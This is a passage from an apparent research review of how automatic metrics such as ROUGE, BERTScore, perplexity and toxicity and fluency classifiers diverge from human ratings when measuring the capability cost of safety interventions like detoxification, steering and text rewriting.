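| chrF | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Kendall's correlation (τ) is the share of system pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the metric agrees with the raters on (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs. ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.41 for relevance therefore means agreement on about 71% of pairs, and ROUGE-L's 0.07 for coherence means agreement on about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

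The last row is the average length of the passages that a system copied word for word from the article. Although it isn't meant as a quality score, it tracked consistency better than any real metric in the table. A system rarely says anything false when it copies, and most of these systems copied heavily. Fabbri and colleagues suggest this is one reason overlap metrics did fairly well on consistency. If so, we shouldn't expect those metrics to detect when a system is accurate in its own words.

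The references themselves were poor. The experts gave them 3.26 for coherence and 3.77 for relevance, while the first three sentences of the article, used as a summary, got 4.16 and 4.14. Many references were bullet points strung together, and some advertised other stories. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) hired six freelance writers to produce better ones, and crowd raters scored them much higher than the originals. Oliva and colleagues report that ROUGE-L agreed better with ratings of faithfulness to the article when the freelancers' summaries were used as references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) proposes the cheaper fix of having a language model write the references, but the score may then partly measure resemblance to that model's writing.

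### How far to trust these correlations

With only 16 systems and 100 articles, the correlations could easily have come out differently. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) estimated this uncertainty in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. They randomly drew 16 systems from the original 16, allowing repeats, drew 100 articles in the same way, and recalculated the correlation. They repeated this many times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

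For ROUGE-2 and SummEval's relevance ratings, that range ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. Deutsch and colleagues doubt that the true value is at either extreme, but the data don't narrow it down much. An older dataset with 58 systems gave a narrower range, 0.49 to 0.74.

Resampling only the articles produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. In a check on one metric, the 95% intervals contained the system-level correlation from held-out data only 58 to 70% of the time. Most of the uncertainty seems to come from which systems are in the study. A researcher who validates a metric on three or four versions of one model can't make up for the small number of systems by adding prompts.

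The systems in such studies also differ more than the ones researchers normally compare. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent papers and found an average reported improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. About a fifth of SummEval's system pairs were that close. On those pairs ROUGE-1's correlation with the raters was 0.08, compared with 0.45 over all pairs. With 24 or so pairs, that is roughly 13 right and 11 wrong. In a second dataset the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.0. BERTScore held up better on SummEval, but it still fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the closest fifth of pairs. (These figures differ from those in the table partly because Deutsch and colleagues averaged each metric over all 11,490 test articles instead of the 100 that people rated.)

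Some of this drop may come from having too few human ratings. When two systems are nearly equal, 100 rated articles may not be enough to show which one people prefer, and Deutsch and colleagues say that this makes firm conclusions difficult. Either way, a fall of half a ROUGE point after a safety intervention is very weak evidence of a capability cost.

### The GPT-3 reversal

Researchers generally assumed that people would notice a difference of 5 ROUGE points or more. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found a case where the gap was that large, but people preferred the summaries with the lower score.

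They compared three systems. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to summarize an article in a given number of sentences. BRIO was the leading specialist summarizer, with one version trained to imitate the CNN/DailyMail references and another trained on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. T0 followed instructions like GPT-3, but had been trained on the reference summaries from both datasets.

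For the human comparison, Goyal and colleagues used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, too recent to have been in the older test sets. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The researchers deliberately did not define quality and asked only which summaries the readers would like to see while browsing the web. The percentages below are majority votes.

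| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: best | BBC: worst | BBC: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |

On the BBC articles, ROUGE-L ranked the three systems in the reverse order of human preference. BERTScore and the other reference-based metrics also ranked GPT-3 below BRIO.

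The comparison has three limitations. The ROUGE scores come from 500 older articles per dataset because the 2022 articles had no references, although Goyal and colleagues saw no obvious difference in GPT-3's quality on the older ones. GPT-3 also wrote longer sentences, which may have led some readers to prefer its summaries. Finally, the three readers unanimously chose GPT-3 on fewer than 30% of articles, so individual readers often preferred another summary. These limitations don't seem enough to justify trusting a metric that was wrong by 20 points.

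The difference is mostly due to the references, which BRIO had learned to imitate and GPT-3 hadn't. On CNN articles, BRIO copied long passages and included many names, dates and percentages, as the reference highlights do, while GPT-3 gave a more general overview in its own words. Readers often liked the overview, but it shared fewer words with the highlights.

XSum's references had a worse problem, because they could contain facts that were missing from the article. The dataset uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the summary and removes it from the text. A system trained on such pairs learns to add details that the text doesn't support. Readers of BRIO's summaries complained of misleading or incorrect information, yet ROUGE could reward unsupported details when they matched the removed sentence.

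T0 beat GPT-3 on ROUGE-L in three of the four datasets that Goyal and colleagues scored. The exception was Newsroom, the only one whose references were not in T0's training data. ROUGE-L scores therefore seem to have depended a good deal on whether a system had been trained on similar references.

Metrics that work without reference summaries didn't solve the problem. DAE, a model that estimates whether an article supports a summary, scored GPT-3 at 0.67 and BRIO at 0.76 on CNN articles, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors when they read GPT-3's summaries. DAE's developers had used reference summaries as examples of accurate text, so it too partly measured resemblance to them. Other metrics of this type needed no references in training, but their designers had tuned them to the mistakes of older systems. In general, these metrics scored a system lower the more it reworded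 the article, as SummEval's figures on copying would suggest.

A safety intervention could easily produce a smaller version of this reversal. If developers train an assistant to attribute contested claims and leave out gory details, its news summaries will share fewer words with references written without those rules, and ROUGE will fall even if readers find the new summaries just as good. The size of the drop doesn't show whether the summaries got worse or only changed, so people have to compare the old and new ones.

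### LLM judges of summaries

An LLM judge doesn't need a reference, so using one should remove this bias. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 metrics with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries. The source documents ranged from short news stories to legal and scientific texts of up to 27,000 words. ROUGE and BLEU correlated weakly or negatively with the ratings, while LLM judges did substantially better, especially on language quality.

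Researchers still test LLM judges on old summaries, though. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared 17 judges with human raters on SummEval's 1,600 summaries, which come from systems from 2019 or earlier. Good agreement on these summaries doesn't guarantee good agreement on summaries from a new kind of system, since the metrics that failed on GPT-3 had also been checked on older systems.

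LLM judges may also be biased in the opposite direction from ROUGE. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected over 94,000 judgments between human-written and LLM-written summaries. For all but one judge, the less the two summaries overlapped, the more often the judge preferred the LLM's. Some of the human summaries came from CNN/DailyMail, whose references SummEval's experts also rated poorly, so part of the preference may be justified. If the rest is bias toward LLM prose, a judge could penalize an intervention for making a model write less like other models.

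### Steering vectors tested on summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, bring these metrics to bear on activation steering, a technique that developers also use for safety. To build a steering vector, they ran a model on about 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, such as positive and negative sentiment. They averaged the model's internal activations at a chosen layer for each side and subtracted one average from the other. During summarization they added the resulting vector *s* to the activations *h* at that layer:

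$$h' = h+\lambda s.$$

The study steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, for sentiment, readability, topic and toxicity. The steering strength λ ranged from −5 to 5, with negative values pushing the text in the opposite direction. Ordinary summaries contain almost no toxic language, so steering away from it had no measurable effect on toxicity. The toxicity results therefore concern attempts to *make* models toxic, which is the reverse of a safety intervention, but the sentiment and readability results still show how steering affects summaries.

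Braun and colleagues computed perplexity, ROUGE, BERTScore and Distinct-2, which measures variety as the share of two-word sequences in a summary that are distinct. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity to the reference summaries stayed about level under sentiment steering at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and declined outside that range. Toxicity steering lowered it substantially at strengths above 1. Beyond a strength of 2 in either direction, similarity and variety fell sharply across models, and the text eventually became repetitive. Quality declined less in larger models.

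To validate the metrics, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judge 250 summaries at each strength on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for steering toward simpler language:

| Strength | Judged faithfulness | BERTScore | Judged fluency | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
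| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Braun and colleagues conclude that the metrics correlate strongly with the judge. The correlation between BERTScore and judged faithfulness is 0.99 across all eleven strengths, but much of that comes from the broken text at the extremes, the same outlier effect as in translation. Across the five strengths from −1 to 1, the correlation is 0.64, though five points are too few for a reliable estimate.

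The mild settings are more informative. Between strengths 0 and 1, BERTScore fell by 0.06 while judged faithfulness fell by only 0.01. Between 1 and 1.5, BERTScore fell by 0.03 while judged faithfulness fell by 0.08. BERTScore probably fell more at first because simpler wording looks less like the references, whether or not it is accurate. Distinct-2 has a similar weakness, since simple language uses a smaller vocabulary and repeats more words. Braun and colleagues also noticed the effect with prompts, where asking for a positive or negative slant slightly lowered similarity to the references, probably because the references were neutral.

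The only human check covered just 25 summaries per setting, in which people counted statements that contradicted the article. Under sentiment steering, the count for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 1 without steering to 3 at a strength of −1.5 and 4 at 1.5. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it rose from 4 to 10 and 9 at the same strengths. In one summary, the smaller model, steered toward positive sentiment, wrote that the airline Finnair "was praised" for reassuring passengers after the MH17 disaster. Without steering, it had written that the airline faced criticism on social media.

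For the larger model, ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about level at these same strengths. The counts are too small to say how common such inventions are, but they suggest that the metrics, which had exaggerated a harmless change under readability steering, missed a real loss of accuracy under sentiment steering. There were no human ratings of coherence, fluency or relevance, so the evidence on those qualities comes only from automatic scores. The lack of ratings matters little for text that has collapsed into repeated words, but it leaves uncertain how much mild steering harms those qualities.

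## Detoxified language models: perplexity and human ratings

Language models learn insults and slurs from web text and sometimes produce them even when the prompt is harmless. *Detoxification* is any method of reducing such output. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) measured its effect on capability both automatically and with human raters. Stronger filtering of the training data generally raised the model's perplexity, but raters saw almost no change in its writing.

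### The interventions and the human study

Welbl and colleagues called a text toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. They scored toxicity with Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on labelled online comments. A score of 0.7 means an estimated 70% probability that the text is toxic.

Their model had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from C4, a large collection of web pages. They detoxified it in three ways, separately and in combination:

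- Training-data filtering removes documents above a chosen toxicity score and trains a new model on the rest. Cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
- Output filtering leaves the model alone. The model writes up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping if a second toxicity classifier scores one below 0.01. If none scores that low, the user gets the one with the lowest score.
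- PPLM, short for "plug and play language model", steers the model while it writes. A small classifier predicts toxicity from the model's internal activations, and PPLM adjusts those activations to lower the prediction without moving far from what the model would otherwise have written.

All three methods reduced toxicity as measured by the automatic score. For toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 was 87% with the original model, 76% with PPLM, 41% with the strictest training filter, 31% with output filtering and 8% with all three combined.

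For the human study, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations per setting, each up to 100 tokens long, and at least three of their 49 raters judged each one. Raters said how toxic the continuation was and whether it was grammatical, comprehensible, and consistent with the prompt in topic and style, answering "yes", "somewhat" or "no". They rated each continuation by itself, without comparing it to another model's.

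### Perplexity rose while ratings stayed level

The table compares the models trained on filtered data with the original model and with a smaller model (417 million parameters) trained on unfiltered data. Perplexity is measured on web texts with toxicity scores below 0.1 ("clean") and of at least 0.5 ("toxic"). LAMBADA tests how well a model guesses the last word of a passage when the answer depends on the wider context. The last three columns are average human ratings, where 1 is the best possible.

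| Model | Perplexity, clean | Perplexity, toxic | LAMBADA | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0 | 13.7 | 50.1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Cut-off 0.2 | 10.3 | 23.6 | 48.5% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Cut-off 0.1 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 43.9% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Cut-off 0.05 | 11.8 | 33.8 | 34.9% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Smaller model | 12.8 | 18.4 | 41.9% | not rated | not rated | not rated |

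(Welbl and colleagues report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. With the strictest filter it rose by 0.17 on clean text and 0.90 on toxic text.)

Much of the increase in perplexity comes from successful detoxification rather than damage to the model. A model that has learned not to write insults should give them a low probability, so its perplexity on toxic text has to go up if the intervention works. Averaging perplexity over all kinds of text would make this success look like a loss of capability. But the strictest filter also raised perplexity by about 18% on clean text and 31% on encyclopedia articles, and those increases are harder to attribute to successful detoxification.

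The raters' answers suggest that even this did not mean the model's writing had got worse. No setting differed from the original model by more than 0.01 in comprehensibility or grammar. Consistency changed most with PPLM, rising from 0.92 to 0.96, although Welbl and colleagues had removed PPLM's most repetitive outputs before the rating.

However, the human study could easily have missed a moderate loss. A text only had to be understandable and free of contradictions to count as comprehensible, so a model could write much duller or vaguer prose without losing points. With 300 texts per setting, chance could also produce a difference of about 4 percentage points in consistency.

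Human ratings of the smaller model would have helped too. If it had scored 0.98 for comprehensibility, like the original, we would know the questions were too easy to detect the loss of two thirds of a model's parameters. If it had scored clearly lower, the filtered models' high ratings would be much better evidence that their writing was undamaged.

The LAMBADA results are another reason not to dismiss the rise in perplexity. The most strictly filtered model had lower perplexity than the smaller model on clean text but scored 7 points worse on LAMBADA. Perplexity on clean text therefore seems to have understated the damage, at least to the ability that LAMBADA tests.

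Studies that compute the perplexity of *generated* text contain clearer false alarms. Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, compared their detoxification method, ADLM, with an earlier one, DExperts. ADLM's text had a higher perplexity (160 versus 96), but 45 raters found it more grammatical and fluent than DExperts's text, and about equally coherent. Kwak and colleagues attribute most of the extra perplexity to incoherent continuations that avoid following a toxic prompt. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar reversal against a competing method.

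In both cases the researchers were testing their own method against a rival's, and Kwak and colleagues used only 20 prompts. Their study is evidence that perplexity can rank two detoxified models wrongly. It doesn't show how much quality either model lost, because people didn't rate the original GPT-2, whose text had a perplexity of 59.

### Abilities that raters could not see

Perplexity on human-written text measures how well a model predicts text whose subjects and wording people chose. Human raters see only what the model itself writes. A model that has lost the ability to discuss a subject may write fluently about something else, so the ratings may not reflect the loss.

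Suppose a model gives each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.1, for a perplexity of 10. After detoxification, it gives one of those tokens a probability of one in ten billion and treats the others as before. Its perplexity on the sentence is now

$$10^{(19\times 1+10)/20}\approx 28.$$

Making one word very unlikely has nearly tripled the perplexity. Raters wouldn't notice anything wrong, because they would only see sentences without that word. The higher perplexity is a false alarm if the word is a slur, but if it's "gay" or "Muslim", the model has lost some of its ability to write about a group of people, which we call lost coverage.

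Welbl and colleagues looked for lost coverage in Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The original model's loss was almost the same for female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Among ethnic groups, the original model's loss was lowest on text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised it most for that group.

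They found the same pattern with dialect. The original model's loss was already higher on tweets in African-American English (AAE) than on those in White-Aligned English (WAE), at 5.53 compared with 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. A likely cause is the classifier used to choose the training documents, which scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets above 0.5 but only 15.4% of the WAE ones. A filter based on it would tend to remove more AAE.

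These results are consistent with lost coverage, but they only measure perplexity. Confirming it would require people using the model to find its text worse in the areas where its perplexity rose most.

### Ratings of text in African-American English

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019: PPLM, output filtering, further training on non-toxic comments, and GeDi, which uses a smaller model to adjust token probabilities. Their test set paired tweets in African American English (AAE) with White-Aligned English (WAE) versions of the same tweets, so the two sets differed in dialect but not in subject.

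Detoxification raised perplexity on non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English (WAE), and raised it more on non-toxic tweets that were in African-American English (AAE) or mentioned a minority identity. PPLM, for example, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the WAE tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned a minority identity. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE, and that ratio grew to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength.

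They then gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect. Three crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2 and chose which was more fluent, which stayed closer to the topic and which better matched the prompt's style. The crowdworkers rated every method except further training as less fluent than the original, and more than 80% of them found GeDi's text less on topic.

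The detoxified models did worse on all three qualities with AAE prompts than with WAE prompts. The difference was greatest for topic, where crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuation only half as often for AAE prompts. GeDi continued one AAE prompt with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

So people saw more damage in the dialect where perplexity had risen more. This is good evidence that at least some of the rise reflects a real loss, and that ratings on ordinary prompts can miss it. It doesn't prove that Welbl and colleagues' model had the same problem, since they report only toxicity ratings for continuations of AAE tweets. The study by Xu and colleagues is also small, and crowdworkers are often unfamiliar with AAE, so their judgments of its style may not be reliable.

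Perplexity was much less useful for comparing detoxification methods. Further training on non-toxic comments raised perplexity, but crowdworkers did not find the text less fluent. Output filtering can't change the underlying model's perplexity, because it only chooses among finished texts, yet crowdworkers rated the filtered text as less fluent.

The two studies also differ on PPLM. Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers found that it made text less fluent, while Welbl and colleagues' raters found its text no less grammatical. The crowdworkers compared two texts directly, which probably makes small differences easier to notice than rating each text separately. Welbl and colleagues' ratings of PPLM also excluded repetitive outputs, which may have raised its scores, and the two studies used different underlying models.

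On balance, perplexity seems to have been a poor guide to how readers would judge the detoxified models' ordinary writing, and a better guide to which subjects and dialects the models had become worse at. Those losses are easier to detect when perplexity is computed separately for each kind of text. African American English (AAE), for example, makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4, so even a severe loss on it would hardly show in an overall average.

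### Why a small rise in perplexity is not reassuring

Even when researchers compute perplexity for each group separately, it can miss severe lost coverage. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a simple form of output filtering. The model generates a text *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the filter accepts it with probability *c*(*x*), and the model tries again after each rejection. The probability that the user eventually gets *x* is

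$$p'(x)=\frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z},$$

where *Z* is the average acceptance rate. Suppose the filter accepts every text with probability at least ε. Since *Z* is at most 1, *p*′(*x*) is at least ε*p*(*x*), and for a text of *n* tokens the loss per token can rise by at most

$$-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}.$$

A badly biased filter might treat every text mentioning a female actor as toxic and accept it only once in 100 million tries. Users would almost never see such a text. But for a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token would rise by at most 0.18, a 20% increase in perplexity, and for a text of 1,000 tokens, perplexity would rise by less than 2%. The penalty for rejecting a document is averaged over all its tokens, so a nearly total ban can look like a slight loss of fluency.

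The proof applies only to output filtering, but Welbl and colleagues think the same problem could affect other methods, including training-data filtering. They conclude that a large rise in loss for one group can show bias, but a small rise doesn't rule it out.

### Toxicity scores after detoxification

Detoxification also made the toxicity classifier less reliable. Settings with lower average classifier scores still generally had lower human toxicity ratings, but the classifier did badly on individual texts with high scores. For example, it gave 0.90 to a description of a refreshing beer. Welbl and colleagues found that, among continuations scoring above 0.75, the average classifier score stayed around 0.85 as detoxification got stronger, while the average human toxicity rating fell almost to zero.

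This can happen even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones:

| Per 1,000 texts | Toxic | Toxic and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before detoxification | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| After detoxification | 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |

The intervention lowers the true toxicity rate from 10% to 0.5%, but the measured rate falls only from 12.5% to 5.4%. Most flags are now wrong because few toxic texts remain. The classifier's overestimate grows from 2.5 points to 4.9, so the intervention has changed the metric's bias.

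In the real data, the rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.49 for the original model. It fell to 0.30 with the strictest training filter and to 0.17 when Welbl and colleagues added output filtering. It rose to 0.59 with PPLM alone and was 0.49 again with all three methods together. Each figure comes from about 300 texts, so small differences mean little, but the correlation clearly doesn't fall with every kind of detoxification.

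The remaining false positives were often about marginalized groups. Among texts that scored above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the original model and 30.2% of those from the model trained with the strictest filter. A developer who kept optimizing the score at that point would mostly be removing harmless text, and would lose more coverage with little or no gain in safety.

The classifier also exaggerated differences between dialects. After the strictest training filter, the chance of at least one high-scoring continuation was 22% for AAE prompts and 14% for WAE prompts. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for WAE, a difference well within the margin of error.

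### Evidence from later models

These results on lost coverage all come from models of 2021 or earlier, which are far smaller than current ones and were not chat assistants. Later detoxification studies have used larger models. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) detoxified Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) and found that scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics mostly fell by about 1% or less, but those tests don't measure writing quality or coverage of particular groups. Perplexity rose, and it rose more on more toxic text, as in 2021.

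The size of the perplexity increase also depends heavily on the model. *UniDetox* (2025) reports that one steering method raised perplexity to 52 on OPT-6.7B but had a comparatively mild effect on LLaMA2-7B, a model of similar size. Applying the 2021 figures to a current model would therefore be risky.

Classifier bias, the suspected cause of lost coverage, is still a problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters for training data and three models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Among web sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the screening model Llama Guard marked as unsafe 38.1% of those that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences in a sample of 500, although the sample deliberately included many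 cases where the systems disagreed.

Reward models, which score answers during the training of chat assistants, have a related weakness. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used rules to translate test conversations into AAE and found that 17 reward models' scores matched the preferred answers about 4 percentage points less often, on average, than on the originals. Neither study measured the effects on models trained with these tools, but both suggest that such models could still lose coverage.

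A gap between dialects can also widen because a model improves more at one than at another. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, had models guess the secret word in transcripts of a word game. Before they were trained as chat assistants, the models did about equally well with American, Indian and Nigerian speakers. Afterwards the gap was as large as 17.1 points, mainly because accuracy had improved most for Americans. Researchers therefore need to compare each group's results with the original model's results for that group, as well as with other groups' results.

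According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API will be available only until December 31, 2026. After that, researchers will not be able to repeat the 2021 study exactly. They will have to measure toxicity with a different classifier and check it against human ratings again.

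## Rewriting toxic text: fluency classifiers and human ratings

A separate program can detoxify text without changing the model, by restating a toxic sentence politely with the same meaning. A company might run it on a chatbot's replies before users see them, or use it to suggest milder wording to someone about to post a comment. The capability cost is whatever meaning or fluency the rewrite loses, which is unusually easy to define because the original sentence is available for comparison.

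Researchers usually give each rewrite three scores. A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that the rewrite is harmless. A similarity score, computed from numerical representations of the rewrite and the original, measures how well the meaning was preserved. The third score, often from another classifier, measures fluency. All three are necessary because a program can do well on two of them and still fail. For example, copying the toxic sentence unchanged preserves its meaning and fluency, and answering everything with "Have a nice day" is harmless and fluent.

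### Multiplying the three scores

*Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) examines how to combine such scores in style transfer, which means changing a text's style while keeping its meaning. Some earlier researchers had averaged each score over the whole test set, then combined the averages. To show the problem with this, Krishna and colleagues wrote a trivial program that copied about 40% of its inputs and replaced the rest with random sentences in the target style. On a test of switching between formal and informal English, the program scored 58.9 by this method, just ahead of two leading systems with 58.7 and 58.5.

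They proposed multiplying the scores for each sentence before averaging:

$$J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}T_i\,M_i\,F_i,$$

where $T_i$, $M_i$ and $F_i$ are the scores of rewrite *i* for style (here, harmlessness), meaning and fluency. The trivial program's score dropped to 7.3, against 20.0 and 18.6 for the two systems, because its copied sentences had the wrong style and its random ones the wrong meaning.

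Multiplying the scores also carries an error in any one of them into the joint score. If the fluency score is 0 or 1, as Krishna and colleagues recommend, a perfect rewrite that the classifier wrongly labels as not fluent gets a joint score of 0.

One faulty score can be enough to reverse a ranking, as two entries in a Russian contest show. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, report these averages for rewrites by people and by a system called ruT5-preproc:

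| | Human rewrites | ruT5-preproc |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (automatic) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Meaning (automatic) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Fluency (automatic) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Product of the three | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Fluency (human ratings) | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Product with human fluency ratings | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The classifier rated the two entries equally fluent, but people found the human rewrites clearly more fluent. Correcting that one score puts the human rewrites ahead. (The official joint scores, which multiply sentence by sentence, are 0.49 and 0.52, so they also rank the human rewrites lower.)

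### What a fluency classifier learns

Krishna and colleagues wanted a better measure of fluency than perplexity, so they trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) to recognize acceptable sentences. Other papers, including *So Different Yet So Alike! Constrained Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022), adopted both the classifier and the sentence-level product.

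In *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) built CoLA from 10,657 example sentences in linguistics textbooks and papers. The linguists who wrote the examples had marked them as acceptable or unacceptable, and about 70% are acceptable. "They can sing" is acceptable, while "Maryann should leaving" and "Kim persuaded it to rain" are not.

Warstadt and colleagues excluded from CoLA sentences that readers can recognize as bad only by using knowledge of the world. One was "Bill fell off the ladder in an hour", which is odd only because falls are quick. They also replaced words outside the 100,000 most frequent in a corpus of British English, so internet slang and misspellings should be rare. A classifier trained on CoLA therefore gets little training in rejecting well-formed but absurd sentences or in judging informal writing.

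Suppose the original is "Your idiot brother wrecked my car and owes me $500". The rewrites below are made up, and the verdicts are what we would expect from the training data, not measured scores.

| Constructed rewrite | Problem | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Your brother repaired my car and owes me $500. | False | Fluent |
| Something happened, and it involved a car. | Nearly empty | Fluent |
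| Many people enjoy driving in the summer. | Off topic | Fluent |
| ur brother wrecked my car n he owe me 500 | None, but informal | Possibly not fluent |

The similarity score should catch the off-topic sentence, but it may well miss the false one, which differs from the original by only a couple of words.

Krishna and colleagues considered the classifier valid because it accepted most of the human-written reference sentences, including 89.7% of those in the formality test. That shows only that it accepts good sentences. The trivial program scored 89.1% on the same test, although most of its output was unrelated to the input. The classifier was right to accept such output, since random human sentences are usually fluent.

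The classifier may also be too lenient toward rewrites. It accepted 90.4% of the formality rewrites from STRAP, Krishna and colleagues' own system. But when people judged a sample, they found that about a quarter of the rewrites with the right style and meaning were ungrammatical.

The classifier errs in the other direction on unusual styles. It accepted only 69.2% of a mixture of unaltered Shakespeare lines and tweets. STRAP's rewrites of the same material scored 81.1% at its most conservative setting, probably largely because they were closer to plain modern English. A safety intervention that makes a model write more formally could raise the score in the same way and so hide a real loss of quality.

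Some of the bias against dialect may come from CoLA's labels. Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students to judge 200 CoLA sentences, and a majority of the five disagreed with the label on 13%. Scanning errors explain perhaps 2 percentage points of this. Warstadt and colleagues attribute the rest to missing context and to differences between the students' dialects and those of the original authors.

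### The Russian contest

Logacheva and colleagues tested the whole scoring method against human ratings. The contest had 875 toxic sentences from Russian social media and 15 entries: ten teams' systems, four baselines and the human rewrites. Between ten and twelve crowd workers judged each rewrite on each of three qualities. A rewrite counted as fluent if it was at least as fluent as the original, which is the right comparison for a capability cost. The human joint score is the share of rewrites that passed on all three.

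There was no Russian version of CoLA, so the organizers trained a classifier to distinguish real sentences from copies with words randomly replaced, deleted or shuffled. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about classifiers trained on CoLA. These are six of the entries:

| Entry | Fluency, automatic | Fluency, human | Joint score, automatic | Joint score, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
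| Adversarial system | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| ruT5-large | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| ruT5-clean | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| ruT5 baseline | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Human rewrites | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Deleting rude words | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

The adversarial system ranked first on the automatic joint score but last in human ratings. Its developers had picked the artificial sentences with the highest automatic scores and added them to its training data. The human rewrites ranked eleventh on the automatic score and first in human ratings.

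The ruT5-large team tuned its system to the metric in a more ordinary way, by generating 20 candidates for each sentence with a larger version of the baseline model and keeping the one with the best automatic joint score. Its automatic score was much higher than the baseline's (0.78 compared with 0.56), but human raters scored the two systems about the same (0.60 and 0.61).

For individual rewrites, the rank correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.42 for toxicity, 0.25 for meaning, 0.14 for the joint score and 0.015 for fluency. Raters also often disagreed with each other about fluency, but combining at least ten judgments kept the estimated error rate in the final fluency labels to 6% or less. Noise in the ratings can therefore hardly explain the near-zero correlation.

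The system-level rank correlation for the joint score was 0.35, but this depends heavily on two unusual entries, the adversarial system and the human rewrites. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published averages is 0.82. The automatic and human scores put the four worst remaining entries in exactly the same order, but their correlation across the other nine is 0.47. As in translation and summarization, the metric was good at identifying poor systems and much less reliable for comparing good ones.

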